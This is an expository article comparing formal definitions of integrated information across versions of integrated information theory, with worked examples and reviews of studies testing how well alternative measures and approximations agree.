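# Formal choices in the definition of integrated information, and how far verdicts on machines depend on them

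## What does integrated information theory compute, and where does the calculation need a choice?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in the early 2000s and has since revised with colleagues. According to IIT, a physical system is conscious to the degree that it is integrated. Integration is, roughly, how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future than its parts would if they were disconnected. Tononi and his colleagues try to derive their formula from what experience is like, whereas most research on consciousness starts from brains or behaviour and looks for what accompanies experience. They begin by listing features that they hold to be true of every conceivable experience: it exists for whoever has it, it is specific, it is a single whole, it has definite borders, and it has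 structure. They call these features axioms, restate each as a requirement on physical systems, and express the requirements mathematically.

The formula has changed several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the version that a later review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), still treats as current. The calculation produces two numbers and a structure. φ_s (system integrated information) determines whether, and where, a set of units counts as one conscious system. The structure is an inventory of the causes and effects inside that system, and IIT identifies it with the experience itself. Φ (structure integrated information) adds up the inventory and gives the amount of consciousness. According to the same review, researchers use the algorithm only to calculate or approximate quantities that go with a system's experience,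 so the calculation does not make consciousness itself a computation.

### The model that goes in

The calculation starts from a set of units, each with a few possible states (usually on and off), the current state of the set, and a table called the transition probability matrix. The table gives the probability of moving from each state of the set to each possible next state. These probabilities are interventional, meaning that they describe what would follow if someone set the system to a given state, including states it never reaches when left alone. Time moves in discrete steps, the number of states is finite, and each unit's next state depends on the present state of the set but not on the other units' next states.

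A very small system will do to show each step. Take two units, A and B, and let each one copy the state that the other had a step earlier. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B on, with certainty. (The numbers for this pair in what follows come from putting it through the published formulas by hand.)

Before the calculation begins, someone has to choose the grain of the description: what counts as a unit, which of its states to distinguish and how long a step lasts. In a brain, as Albantakis and colleagues note, the units might be regions, neurons, molecules or something finer, and the steps might last anything from minutes to microseconds. Formally, IIT 4.0 leaves no choice, because the right grain is the one at which φ_s is highest. But nobody can run that search on a real system, so in practice whoever builds the model picks the grain. The model also assumes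 that units have no memory. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) state this assumption explicitly in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, the paper behind IIT 2.0, and leave units with memory to future work.

A candidate system is any set of units within a larger modelled universe. Each candidate is evaluated separately, and the formula needs a rule for the units left outside. This rule has changed more than once. Balduzzi and Tononi averaged over every input that the outside units could send, with equal weight. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that introduced IIT 3.0, held the outside units at their actual past and present states. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, held them at their present state for both causes and effects. The published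 text of the same version, which appeared less than a year later in 2023, keeps that rule for effects, but for causes it averages over the outside units' earlier states, weighting each by its probability given the present state.

### The selected cause and the selected effect

The next step finds the one future state that the present state does most to bring about. For a possible next state, written $\bar s$, IIT 4.0 defines the intrinsic effect information as

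$$ii_e(s,\bar s)=p_e(\bar s\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar s\mid s)}{p_e(\bar s)}$$

where $s$ is the present state, $p_e(\bar s\mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ leads to $\bar s$, and $p_e(\bar s)$ is the chance level, the probability of $\bar s$ averaged over all present states with equal weight. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor in front, which Albantakis and colleagues call selectivity, shrinks the result when several outcomes share the probability. The unit is the "ibit", for intrinsic bit.

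For the copying pair, the correct next state has probability 1 against a chance level of 1/4, which gives 2 ibits. All other next states have probability 0 and score 0. In the theory, the state with the highest score is called the selected effect, $s'_e$. Similarly, the selected cause, $s'_c$, is the earlier state with the highest score as a source of the present one. The system need not have actually been in the selected cause state or go on to enter the selected effect state, since outside influences can also affect its state.

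This step involves three choices. One is the measure of difference. If the copying is noisy and each unit copies correctly nine times in ten, the correct next state has probability 0.81, and the formula gives 1.37 ibits, or 1.70 without the selectivity factor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure that IIT 2.0 used, averages the logarithm over all possible states and gives 1.06 bits. Albantakis and colleagues defend their measure, the intrinsic difference, with a proof that only it has certain properties. They add that their formula on the cause side is not strictly an intrinsic difference, because the factor in front comes from Bayes' rule.

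Another choice is to evaluate a single state rather than compare whole distributions. "Chance" in these formulas means that every state of the system is equally likely beforehand, however rarely the system visits some of them. Albantakis and colleagues prefer this assumption to observed frequencies because they think the measure should describe what the system is for itself, independently of any observer. Observed frequencies would be more natural for describing how a system actually behaves.

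### The cut, and the formula for φ_s

The theory next uses cuts to test whether the system is one thing or several. A cut divides the candidate system into two or more parts and, for each part, replaces its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both with noise. This means that a unit that loses an input behaves as it would on average if every state of that input were equally likely.

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023), which introduced φ_s, explains why the cuts have a direction. A part belongs to a system only if influence runs both ways between it and the rest. If influence runs only one way, as in a purely feed-forward network, where signals never return, some one-way cut makes no difference and φ_s is exactly zero. A rule that allowed only two-way cuts would not guarantee this result.

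Call a cut $\theta$. The difference that it makes on the effect side and on the cause side is

$$\varphi_e(s,\theta)=p_e(s'_e\mid s)\left|\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}\right|_+$$

$$\varphi_c(s,\theta)=p_c^{\leftarrow}(s'_c\mid s)\left|\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid s'_c)}{p_c^{\theta}(s\mid s'_c)}\right|_+$$

A superscript $\theta$ marks a probability after the cut, and probabilities without it are for the intact system. In the second line, $p_c(s\mid s'_c)$ is the probability that the selected cause leads to the present state, and $p_c^{\leftarrow}(s'_c\mid s)$ is the probability that the present state came from that cause, calculated by Bayes' rule with a prior that makes all earlier states equally likely. The bars with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so a cut that makes the selected state more probable counts as making no difference. The 2022 preprint doesn't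 have these bars. The form is the same as before, except that the probability after the cut replaces the chance level.

Each cut then gets the lesser of its two values, and φ_s is that lesser value at the minimum partition, $\theta'$:

$$\varphi_s(s)=\min\{\varphi_c(s,\theta'),\ \varphi_e(s,\theta')\}$$

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\min\{\varphi_c(s,\theta),\ \varphi_e(s,\theta)\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|}$$

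Here the cut makes $k$ parts. Part $i$ contains $|S^{(i)}|$ units, and the cut stops $|X^{(i)}|$ other units from influencing that part. The sum in the denominator is the number of connections the cut could break if every unit were connected to every other. Marshall and colleagues proved that it also equals the largest value φ_s could take across that cut in any system of the same size. Dividing by this sum is the normalization. Without some such factor, a cut that breaks few connections would tend to be identified as the weakest link for that reason alone.

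The normalization only helps to choose the cut. The φ_s used in the next step is the raw loss across that cut, not the loss per connection.

The copying pair can be cut in three ways, by severing the line from A to B, the line from B to A, or both. Severing one line makes one unit's next state a coin toss, so the probability of the selected effect falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Severing both lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The cause side gives the same figures. Dividing each loss by the number of connections severed gives all three cuts a score of 1.

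The minimum is therefore not unique even for the simplest loop, and another rule has to break the tie. Albantakis and colleagues take the tied cut with the largest raw value, which gives the pair a φ_s of 2 ibits. Balduzzi and Tononi took the one with the smallest raw value. Using that rule in IIT 4.0 would lower the same pair's φ_s to 1 ibit.

Taking the lesser of cause and effect is also a choice. IIT 4.0 derives it from the principle of minimal existence: "nothing exists more than the least it exists." IIT 2.0 counted only causes, so the two versions sometimes disagree about whether a system counts as an entity at all. Suppose B copies A, but A is unaffected by B. Balduzzi and Tononi give a pair like this 1 bit of integrated information and treat it as an entity in its own right. In IIT 4.0 its φ_s is zero, because the influence runs only one way.

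### Exclusion

Many overlapping sets of units in the same universe can have a φ_s above zero, such as a set and the same set with a neighbour added or one unit removed. Under IIT's rule of exclusion, only the set with the highest φ_s among overlapping candidates is conscious, and it is called a complex. The search then repeats among the remaining units until it has divided the universe into complexes that share no units.

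The copying pair is a complex if it stands alone, since neither unit has any effect on itself. Under IIT, two real units of this kind would therefore be barely conscious, provided that no overlapping system at any grain had a higher φ_s. Oizumi and colleagues accept results of this sort, and say that their own version of the theory implies that simple systems can be minimally conscious.

Exclusion is also why the earlier choices matter so much. Albantakis and colleagues work through a universe of three noisy units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a φ_s of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and the single unit a has 0.04, so aB is the complex and C is not part of it. A variant of the measure that lowered aB's score by a quarter and left the others unchanged would make the full set the complex, and the conscious system would then include C. *How to be an integrated information theorist without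 losing your body*, a paper on this step of the theory, states that the losing candidates exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious entity and do not "truly exist".

The scores in this example have changed once. In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues scored the single unit at 0.06 rather than 0.04. The new rule for outside units is probably the reason, which would explain why the score of the full set, which has no units outside it, did not change. The order of the scores stayed the same, but the definitions don't guarantee that it would under every other revision.

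The same reversal would have changed less in IIT 2.0, where a set of units was a complex if its value was above zero and no larger set containing it had a strictly higher value. Complexes could also overlap. Under that rule, the three published numbers make both aB and aBC complexes. If the order of the numbers were reversed, aB would no longer qualify but aBC still would, so C belongs to a conscious system in both cases.

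### From φ_s to Φ

Only for a complex does the calculation go on to Φ. It takes every subset of the complex's units, from single units up to the whole, and looks for the units within the complex over which that subset has its most irreducible cause and its most irreducible effect. The routine is much the same as before: selected states, cuts, a minimum, the lesser of cause and effect. A subset that passes, together with its cause and effect, is a distinction, with a value φ_d. It counts only if its cause and effect agree with the states that the system as a whole selected. Where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same states, the overlap is a relation, with a value φ_r. Then

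$$\Phi=\sum\varphi_d+\sum\varphi_r$$

with the sums running over all distinctions and all relations. No cut of the whole system enters into Φ. Nor is the sum the only possible total: IIT 3.0 had no explicit relations, and its Φ took in only those distinctions that the minimum partition affected.

Systems with the same φ_s can have very different values of Φ. In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits of three units. Each circuit counts eight coins before it opens a tollbooth gate, and all three step through the same cycle of eight global states. Two of the circuits have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one unit sends signals to the other two and gets none back, so the circuit's φ_s is zero and it splits into two smaller complexes. Since exclusion depends on φ_s alone, a formal choice that reverses the order of two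 candidates with similar φ_s could select a system with several times as much consciousness as the other, or a fraction as much.

The amount of computation grows very fast with the number of units. A system of n units can have up to $2^{(2^n-1)}-1$ relations, which is 127 for three units and more than two billion for five. Shortcuts exist for the sum over relations, but the calculation must still search over subsets, cuts and grains. Albantakis and colleagues concede that a full analysis is possible only for idealized systems of a few units.

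### Three versions side by side

Both the formulas and the order of the steps have changed between versions of the theory. In IIT 2.0 one number, written φ, measured how much more the system's present state reveals about its past than the separate parts do. Oizumi and colleagues added effects and the rule of exclusion. They also built the inventory of causes and effects before cutting the system, so a single Φ both picked the complex and measured its consciousness. IIT 4.0 again finds the complex first, and it uses one number to pick the complex and another to measure its consciousness.

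IIT 3.0 also introduced the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under this measure, states that differ in two units are further apart than states that differ in one. IIT 3.0 defines the minimum partition as the one that makes the least difference, without the size factor used in the versions before and after it. Of the four choices in the table, only the even weighting of earlier states stayed the same from 2008 to 2023. Albantakis and colleagues still describe the theory as work in progress.

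| | IIT 2.0 (2008) | IIT 3.0 (2014) | IIT 4.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance measure | Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all earlier states | Earth mover's distance, between distributions and between whole inventories of causes and effects | Intrinsic difference, at one selected effect state; a close analogue at one selected cause state |
| Permitted cuts | Any division into parts that treat one another as noise, with the undivided system as a special case; most worked examples use two parts | One-way cuts between subsets of units | Two or more parts, each of which loses its inputs, its outputs or both |
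| Normalization | Maximum entropy of the smallest part, times the number of other parts | None in the definition of the minimum partition | Number of connections that the cut could break |
| Prior over states | Uniform over earlier states | Uniform over earlier states; for next states, uniform inputs to every unit | Uniform over earlier states; for next states, an equal-weight average over all present states |

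## How many definitions of integrated information are there, and do they agree?

The three versions in the table above are the definitions that IIT's developers have put forward as the theory. Other researchers have proposed many more, mostly for a practical reason. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, pointed out that the IIT 2.0 measure applies only to systems with discrete states and no memory. Such systems are unusual in biology, so neuroscientists could rarely use the measure. Barrett and Seth proposed two substitutes that work on ordinary recordings, and other researchers later proposed more. The researchers who wrote these formulas settled the open choices in different ways.

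### An imitation made of two parts

The most systematic count, Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016), treats nearly all of these measures as variations on one idea. If a system is notionally divided into two parts, A and B, integrated information is how far the system's behaviour differs from an approximation in which the parts do not affect each other.

The real system has one large table of probabilities, in which the next state of A may depend on the present state of B and the other way round. The imitation has two small tables, one for each part:

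$$p(x_1^A,x_1^B\mid x_0^A,x_0^B)\;\approx\;M^A(x_1^A\mid x_0^A)\;M^B(x_1^B\mid x_0^B)$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, $x_1$ is the next one, and $M^A$ and $M^B$ are the small tables. The real table gives probabilities $p$, the imitation gives $q$, and the score for this cut is the distance between them, $d(p,q)$. The system's score is the lowest score across all cuts. Calculating it requires choosing how to build the small tables, which probabilities to compare, how much to assume about the present state, and which distance to use.

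Tegmark calls building the small tables "factorization" and lists five ways to do it. One is noising, the method IIT itself uses for its cuts. Noising replaces B's influence on A with random input in which every value is equally likely. A milder method also uses random input, but with the frequencies that B actually shows. Unlike noising, it works for voltages and other continuous quantities, where "every value equally likely" has no meaning because the range has no end.

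Both kinds of noise can make the imitation needlessly bad, which inflates the score. The other three recipes therefore search for the small tables that fit best. They differ in what "best" refers to: all states together, the present state alone, or the present state with the errors then averaged over all states. Tegmark proved that the all-states recipe and the averaging recipe always pick the same tables. For the all-states recipe the answer is also very simple, at least when the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each part's best table is its own track record, meaning how often it goes from each of its states to each other one, with the rest of the system ignored. The score then reduces to

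$$\varphi = I(x^A;x^B)-I(x_0^A;x_0^B)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and $x^A$ stands for the present and next states of A taken together. In words, the score is how much the histories of the two parts reveal about each other, minus what their starting states already revealed.

Fitting the tables to the present state alone is a mistake, because every deterministic system would then score zero, however tightly its parts work together. Once the present state of such a system is known, its next state is certain, and a certain outcome can be split without error into a certain outcome for A and a certain outcome for B.

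The next decision is what to compare. Tegmark's options are the whole system at both moments, the whole system at the next moment, the next state of one part, or the past state of one part. Comparing less makes a low score more likely. In his example, A is the light-sensitive cells of the retina and B is the rest of the brain. Ignoring the retina makes the brain's next state harder to predict, so comparing the whole system's next state gives a score above zero. The brain doesn't help predict the retina's next state, so comparing that state alone gives zero. IIT's developers want a zero in such cases, but others don't insist on it.

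Definitions also differ in how much they assume an observer knows about the present state. The observer may know only how often each state occurs, only the frequencies for each part but not how the parts go together, or the exact state. IIT takes the last option, on the ground that a conscious system knows its own state. Tegmark also considered treating all states as equally likely, but left this option out as unsuitable for most physical systems. In a brain, it would mean that typical neurons fire about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure. However, IIT's own measures make that assumption about earlier states, while Tegmark's scheme uses it only in the noising recipe. Because IIT is meant to describe what a system is for itself, not how it usually behaves, the disagreement is about the measure's purpose, and no calculation would settle it.

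Tegmark lists seven options from the literature for the distance measure, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in IIT 2.0 and the earth mover's distance used in IIT 3.0.

### From 420 combinations to seven

Five recipes, four comparisons, three states of knowledge and seven distances make 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 possible measures. Most of them don't survive inspection. The distance can be set aside first, because changing it never alters whether a measure is always zero or has no definite value. That leaves 60 combinations, and the table shows what becomes of them. (The counts come from going through Tegmark's list of exceptions by hand.)

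| How the small tables are built | Combinations | Kept | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 12 | 4 | 8 undefined |
| Noise with observed frequencies | 12 | 4 | 8 undefined |
| Best fit over all states | 12 | 7 | 4 always zero, 1 duplicate |
| Best fit for the present state | 12 | 1 | 3 undefined, 2 always zero, 2 duplicates, 4 absent from the final list |
| Best fit for the present state, on average | 12 | 0 | All duplicate the best fit over all states |

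Tegmark ends up with 21 formulas, of which only 16 come from the grid with the distance held fixed. The other five are a measure that Barrett and Seth had proposed, one that uses a different distance, and three that each take the smaller value of two of the 16. So "420 options shrink to 21" is a fair summary of the survey, although the 21 are not simply the options left after the rest were eliminated.

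He then judged the formulas by a list of desirable properties. Four of these, he writes, are generally agreed to be important: a measure should never be negative, should stay finite even for systems with infinitely many states, should not be zero for every deterministic system, and should be zero when the two parts don't interact. Four others have defenders but no consensus. These are being zero when influence runs only into a part, being zero when it runs only out of it, depending on the present state, and using a distance that is the same in both directions. He also rated each formula for how easy it is to interpret and compute.

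Some formulas had serious flaws. Two can give a positive score to parts that don't interact, because they count initial correlations. Four more give tiny values in practice. Tegmark explains that these values would be exactly zero with the best-fitting tables, so they measure only how poor the noised tables are. Another rarely rises much above 0.28 bits, whatever the system. Of the nine remaining candidates, six formed three pairs, each with one measure for causes and one for effects. Tegmark merged each pair by taking the smaller value, as IIT 3.0 does. Adding the IIT 3.0 measure brought his final list to seven.

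Tegmark removed undefined, empty and duplicate formulas on logical grounds, but the last steps in reaching his seven finalists were matters of judgement, and he did not apply even the agreed properties strictly. According to his own table, two of the seven can become infinite: the IIT 3.0 measure, and a hybrid he calls "2.5" because it combines the distance of IIT 2.0 with the cause-and-effect minimum of IIT 3.0. Applying the agreed properties strictly would therefore have eliminated the theory's official measure. IIT's developers, who define their measure only for finite systems, would be unlikely to accept that as a defect. The finalists also differ on the contested properties. Some depend on the present state and others don't, and only the IIT 3.0 measure uses a symmetric distance.

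Tegmark's survey covers integration, not consciousness, which he says may have further requirements, such as the exclusion that IIT imposes. A formula on his list can therefore be a good measure of integration without necessarily measuring experience. The number of possible definitions is also not limited to 420, because his grid leaves out several choices. It doesn't cover how to compare cuts of unequal size, which he names as an open difficulty, or cuts into more than two parts, the time step, or ties. IIT 4.0, which appeared seven years later, also falls outside the grid because it scores one selected state instead of comparing whole distributions, and its cuts have a direction.

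It can even be unclear which formula in such a scheme is the official measure. Tegmark describes one of his noised formulas, which concerns the past of one part, as precisely the IIT 2.0 measure. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, write the same 2008 measure as a comparison between the reconstructed past of the whole system and the product of the parts' separate reconstructions. For the earlier example of two units that each copy the other's last state, their formula gives 2 bits, while a measure confined to the past of one unit can give at most 1.

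In the numerical experiments in Tegmark's survey, however, uniform noise, observed noise and the best fit usually gave similar values over a wide range of systems, and he calls the choice among them relatively minor. Two of his finalists, the best-fit measure over both moments and a close relative that uses a different distance, gave nearly the same numbers in 3,000 randomly generated examples. But he also describes a system for which one of these two measures gives 1 bit and the other gives 0. It consists of two bits that always match each other and that a common random source resets at every step, so nothing carries over from one moment to the next.

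Tegmark regards it as debatable whether a shared source of noise should count as integration. No information passes between the parts, but shared information flows into both and links them. Much of the disagreement in later simulations depends on whether shared noise counts.

### One formula becomes two

All official versions of the theory use interventional probabilities, whereas the practical variants use the observed frequencies of the system's states. Mediano and colleagues show that this change turns the IIT 2.0 measure into two different measures.

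Averaged over states, that measure can be written as a loss of information or as a gain in uncertainty:

$$\varphi=I(X_{t-1};X_t)-\sum_k I(M^k_{t-1};M^k_t)$$

$$\tilde\varphi=\sum_k H(M^k_{t-1}\mid M^k_t)-H(X_{t-1}\mid X_t)$$

$X$ is the whole system, $M^k$ is its $k$-th part, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the earlier state once the later one is known. The first line is the whole-minus-sum measure, which is the information the whole system's present state gives about its past, minus the total information the parts' present states each give about their own pasts. The second line is stochastic interaction, which is the extra uncertainty about the past that results from considering the parts separately.

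If every earlier state is equally likely, the two are the same number. The parts are then independent of each other at the start, and there is nothing else for the formulas to disagree about. With observed frequencies the parts are usually correlated, and for a cut into two the formulas differ by exactly that correlation:

$$\tilde\varphi=\varphi+I(M^1_t;M^2_t)$$

Stochastic interaction and the whole-minus-sum measure both derive from the same official formula, and Mediano and colleagues call them equally valid, but only the whole-minus-sum measure can be negative. Tegmark gives the simplest case, in which two bits never change, don't interact and happen to match. The whole system carries 1 bit from past to present, each part carries the same bit separately, and the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative amount of integration makes no sense. Mediano and colleagues prefer to interpret negative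 values as a sign that the parts hold overlapping information about the future. Under that interpretation negative values are harmless, but the measure no longer quantifies how integrated a system is.

The formulas can give very different values even for the copying pair, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose first that all four of its states occur equally often. Tegmark's best-fit measure over both moments gives 2 bits. Comparing only the next state of A, with the present state known, gives 1 bit. Comparing the next state of the whole pair, with the present state unknown, gives 0, because the real pair and the imitation both make every next state equally likely. The recipe fitted to the present state also gives 0, because the pair is deterministic.

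If the pair starts with A on and B off and is left undisturbed, it alternates forever between that state and the opposite one. Someone who only observed it would see each unit flip at every step, and could predict each perfectly from its own past. Calculated from these observations, stochastic interaction is 0 and the whole-minus-sum measure is −1 bit. IIT 4.0 still gives the same pair a φ_s of 2 ibits, because its calculation includes the states in which A and B match, which the undisturbed pair would never reach.

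This example is extreme because the pair has no noise and visits only half of its states, whereas most recordings are more varied. But it shows that a practical variant can miss the official value completely even when the data and arithmetic are correct.

### Six measures on the same networks

Simulations can test whether the variants at least rise and fall together on less artificial systems. Researchers who introduce a new measure often also introduce a new rule for choosing the cut, so when two measures disagreed in earlier comparisons, either the measure itself or the rule could have been responsible. To avoid this problem, Mediano and colleagues considered only cuts into two equal halves for every measure that depends on choosing a cut, which also removes any need to adjust for size.

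They compared six measures. Besides the two just described, these were:

- integrated synergy, the predictive information that the parts hold only jointly and that no part could supply alone;
- the decoder-based measure of Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, which is the information lost when one reconstructs the past as though the parts were unconnected;
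- geometric integrated information, the distance to the nearest system whose parts have no connections but may still be correlated;
- causal density, the average flow of information from one unit to another, with the influence of all the others taken out.

Mediano and colleagues included causal density as a comparison, since it has a different origin from the other measures and involves no search for a weakest link. Synergy and the geometric measure don't fit into Tegmark's grid, although both existed when he drew it up. Synergy also requires a definition of redundancy, the information that several parts share, and specialists have not agreed on one.

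The test systems were networks of units with continuous values. At each step, a unit's new value was a weighted sum of the values of the units connected to it, plus noise drawn from a bell curve. The experimenters could vary the strength and arrangement of the connections and how strongly the noise was correlated across units.

The six measures behaved differently even in a system of two units, each influencing itself and the other with a weight of 0.4. As the noise became more correlated, stochastic interaction rose without limit, and the geometric measure did not change. Synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density fell towards zero, and the whole-minus-sum measure fell below zero.

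When the noise is independent, the whole-minus-sum measure is 0.12 bits, synergy is 0.28 bits and stochastic interaction is 0.30 bits. The whole-minus-sum measure falls to zero when the noise correlation is only about 0.15, and it approaches −0.74 bits as the correlation approaches 1. The total information that the pair carries from one step to the next stays at 0.74 bits throughout.

Mediano and colleagues think that a good measure should fall to zero as the noise in the two units becomes identical, because the units then turn into copies of each other. Three of the six measures do. Someone who takes the other side in the dispute about shared noise would give this standard less weight.

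The pattern did not hold in larger networks. The table shows how each measure changed as the noise became more strongly correlated in the pair, in an eight-unit network that a search algorithm had tuned for a high whole-minus-sum score, and in randomly wired networks with a fixed overall connection strength.

| Measure | Two units | Tuned network of eight units | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
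| Whole-minus-sum | Falls, becomes negative | Small effect, stays positive | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Synergy | Falls to zero | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Decoder-based | Falls to zero | Falls a little | Rises |
| Geometric | No change | Rises slightly | Rises moderately |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Falls a little | Falls |

Synergy and the decoder-based measure agree in the pair but move in opposite directions in both of the larger tests, and the one that rises in the first test falls in the second. It would be hard to predict how a measure will respond to another system from its formula or from its behaviour on one small example.

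These results bear less directly on IIT 4.0 than they might appear to. The model behind IIT 4.0 does not allow units to share noise, so the official calculation excludes the systems that produce the largest disagreements in the table. A defender of the theory could ask for the source of the shared noise to be modelled as another unit.

That reply doesn't apply to the next experiment, in which the noise was independent. Mediano and colleagues ranked six networks of eight units, all scaled to the same overall coupling. Two came from earlier work and had been optimised for high whole-minus-sum scores. One of these had graded connections, and the other had connections that were either present or absent. In a small-world network, most links are local and a few cross long distances.

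| Network | Rank by geometric measure and synergy | Rank by whole-minus-sum and decoder-based measures | Rank by stochastic interaction and causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimised, graded connections | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Small-world network | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Optimised, present-or-absent connections | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Every unit connected to every other | 6 | 6 | 6 |

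The measures agree much better here. All six place the same two networks at the top and the same one at the bottom, and the rank correlations between the three columns, calculated from the table, lie between 0.77 and 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). The measures differ on which of the top two networks ranks first and on the order in the middle. Mediano and colleagues wrote in the preprint that every measure except stochastic interaction ranked the one-way ring first. The published text correctly adds causal density as an exception.

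Some of this agreement probably arises because Mediano and colleagues made the networks comparable by adjusting each to a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which any pattern of activity is multiplied at each step, and at 1 or above the activity would no longer settle. Networks with the same spectral radius can still carry very different amounts of information. In the one-way ring, all eight independent patterns of activity fade by a factor of 0.9 at each step, whereas in the fully connected network one pattern does and the other seven die out almost at once. By hand calculation, the ring carries about 9.6 bits from one step to the next and the fully connected network about 1.3. A cut can remove only a little information from a network that carries so little, whichever formula one uses. Consistent with this explanation, the geometric measure and synergy rank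 the networks in exactly the same order as the total information carried, which is calculated without any cut.

Which network scores highest also depends on the strength of the connections. A footnote in the preprint by Mediano and colleagues reports that at a spectral radius of 0.5, the value used in the earlier work, the two optimised networks have the highest whole-minus-sum scores, rather than the ring. The ranking changed even though the definition stayed the same. So even when several measures agree on a ranking at one connection strength, any one of them may rank the networks differently at another.

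Small-world networks, which have the kind of structure that network scientists call complex, do poorly in the table, and none of the measures tends to rank them highly. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of around −0.4 between a standard index of small-world structure and the geometric, decoder-based and synergy measures. The rankings they print give weaker correlations, −0.2 for the geometric and synergy measures and about zero for the decoder-based one. Neither set of figures means much, because only six networks were compared.

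Mediano and colleagues concluded that synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density deserve further development, and that the whole-minus-sum measure is too erratic to use on data. They recommended the first three as measures of dynamical complexity, a balance between parts that act together and parts that act independently, but not as measures of consciousness. They also warned against treating any of the six measures as a generalization or approximation of the official measures in IIT 2.0 and 3.0.

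### Do the cheaper measures track the official one?

The Gaussian simulations could not answer the question this warning raises, because IIT's official measures are not defined for continuous systems. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) instead used systems small enough for the full IIT 3.0 calculation and compared the result with measures that are easier to compute. It tested 2,032 randomly wired networks of three to six on–off units, with 61,224 states in total. Each unit switches on if its excitatory inputs outnumber its inhibitory ones.

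The comparison covered two kinds of substitute for the official formula, which are easily confused. An approximation follows the official formula but skips some of the work, so it estimates the official value with some possible error. A heuristic, as Nilsen and colleagues call it, or a proxy, as others would, is a separate formula that captures part of the same intuition. Whether its value tracks the official one is an empirical question.

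PyPhi, the software researchers use to calculate IIT's quantities, offers several approximations as options. One, called "cut one", considers only cuts that separate a single unit from the rest of the system. Another, "no new concepts", assumes that cutting a system can weaken or destroy the causes and effects in its inventory but never create any, so the program doesn't have to rebuild the inventory after every cut. Nilsen and colleagues added two shortcuts that skip the search for the complex. One takes the whole network as the complex, and the other first removes the units that cannot belong to it, such as those that receive no input.

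In the table, a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement with IIT 3.0. The right-hand column uses the highest value a network reaches in any of its states, since most proxies give one figure for a whole network.

| Stand-in | Agreement state by state | Agreement on the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one (approximation) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| No new concepts (approximation) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Complex after removing units that cannot belong (approximation) | 0.955 | 0.987 |
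| Whole network as complex (approximation) | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| IIT 2.0 | 0.622 | 0.838 |
| Tegmark's "2.5" hybrid | 0.473 | 0.832 |
| Number of states the network can reach | – | 0.827 |
| Decoder-based measure | – | 0.816 |
| How badly the activity compresses | – | 0.722 |
| Stochastic interaction | – | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.306 |

(The approximations were scored with ordinary correlation and the rest with rank correlation, which checks only whether two measures put the networks in the same order.)

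The approximations did very well, but they save little time. Each added unit makes the full calculation take more than fifty times as long, and it stops being practical at around ten to twelve units. The approximations' running time also grows exponentially, so they extend that limit only slightly. PyPhi can also search cuts into any number of parts instead of only two. The results of the two searches were close, with one accounting for 92 per cent of the variation in the other state by state. This option also defines a permissible cut a little differently, so the difference in results is not due only to the number of parts.

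Among the proxies, the decoder-based measure, which Mediano and colleagues prefer, did much better than stochastic interaction. But counting the states that a network can reach did just as well, although it involves no cut and no notion of integration. Part of the apparent success came from easy cases. Many of the networks had a highest value of exactly 0, because they were not integrated at all, or exactly 1, typically because they were simple loops. When Nilsen and colleagues removed both groups, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.70 for the decoder-based measure and from 0.83 to 0.70 for the count of states.

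Networks with a low score on a proxy nearly always had a low IIT 3.0 value, but those with a high score could have almost any value. On the decoder-based measure, a distinct cluster of networks had high scores and very low IIT 3.0 values. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that proxies may be useful for comparing groups of networks or ruling out a high value, but are unreliable for judging a single system, which is usually the goal when assessing a machine.

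Even this result may overstate the agreement, because the networks were tiny, free of noise and made of only one type of unit. Nilsen and colleagues note that earlier work with more varied units found lower correlations, and they think the type of network is the likely reason. They treat agreement on small systems as necessary for using a measure to test IIT, but it is not sufficient, because nobody can calculate the official value for a large network to check whether the agreement continues.

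Most of the disagreement described so far is between practical variants and does not by itself refute IIT 4.0. Its developers never claimed that stochastic interaction or causal density measures consciousness, and none of these studies calculated φ_s, which did not exist yet. But the disagreement does weaken experiments that test the theory through a proxy. If a proxy fails to track consciousness, IIT's defenders can blame the proxy, but by the same reasoning they cannot count a proxy's success as support for IIT. Nilsen and colleagues make both points.

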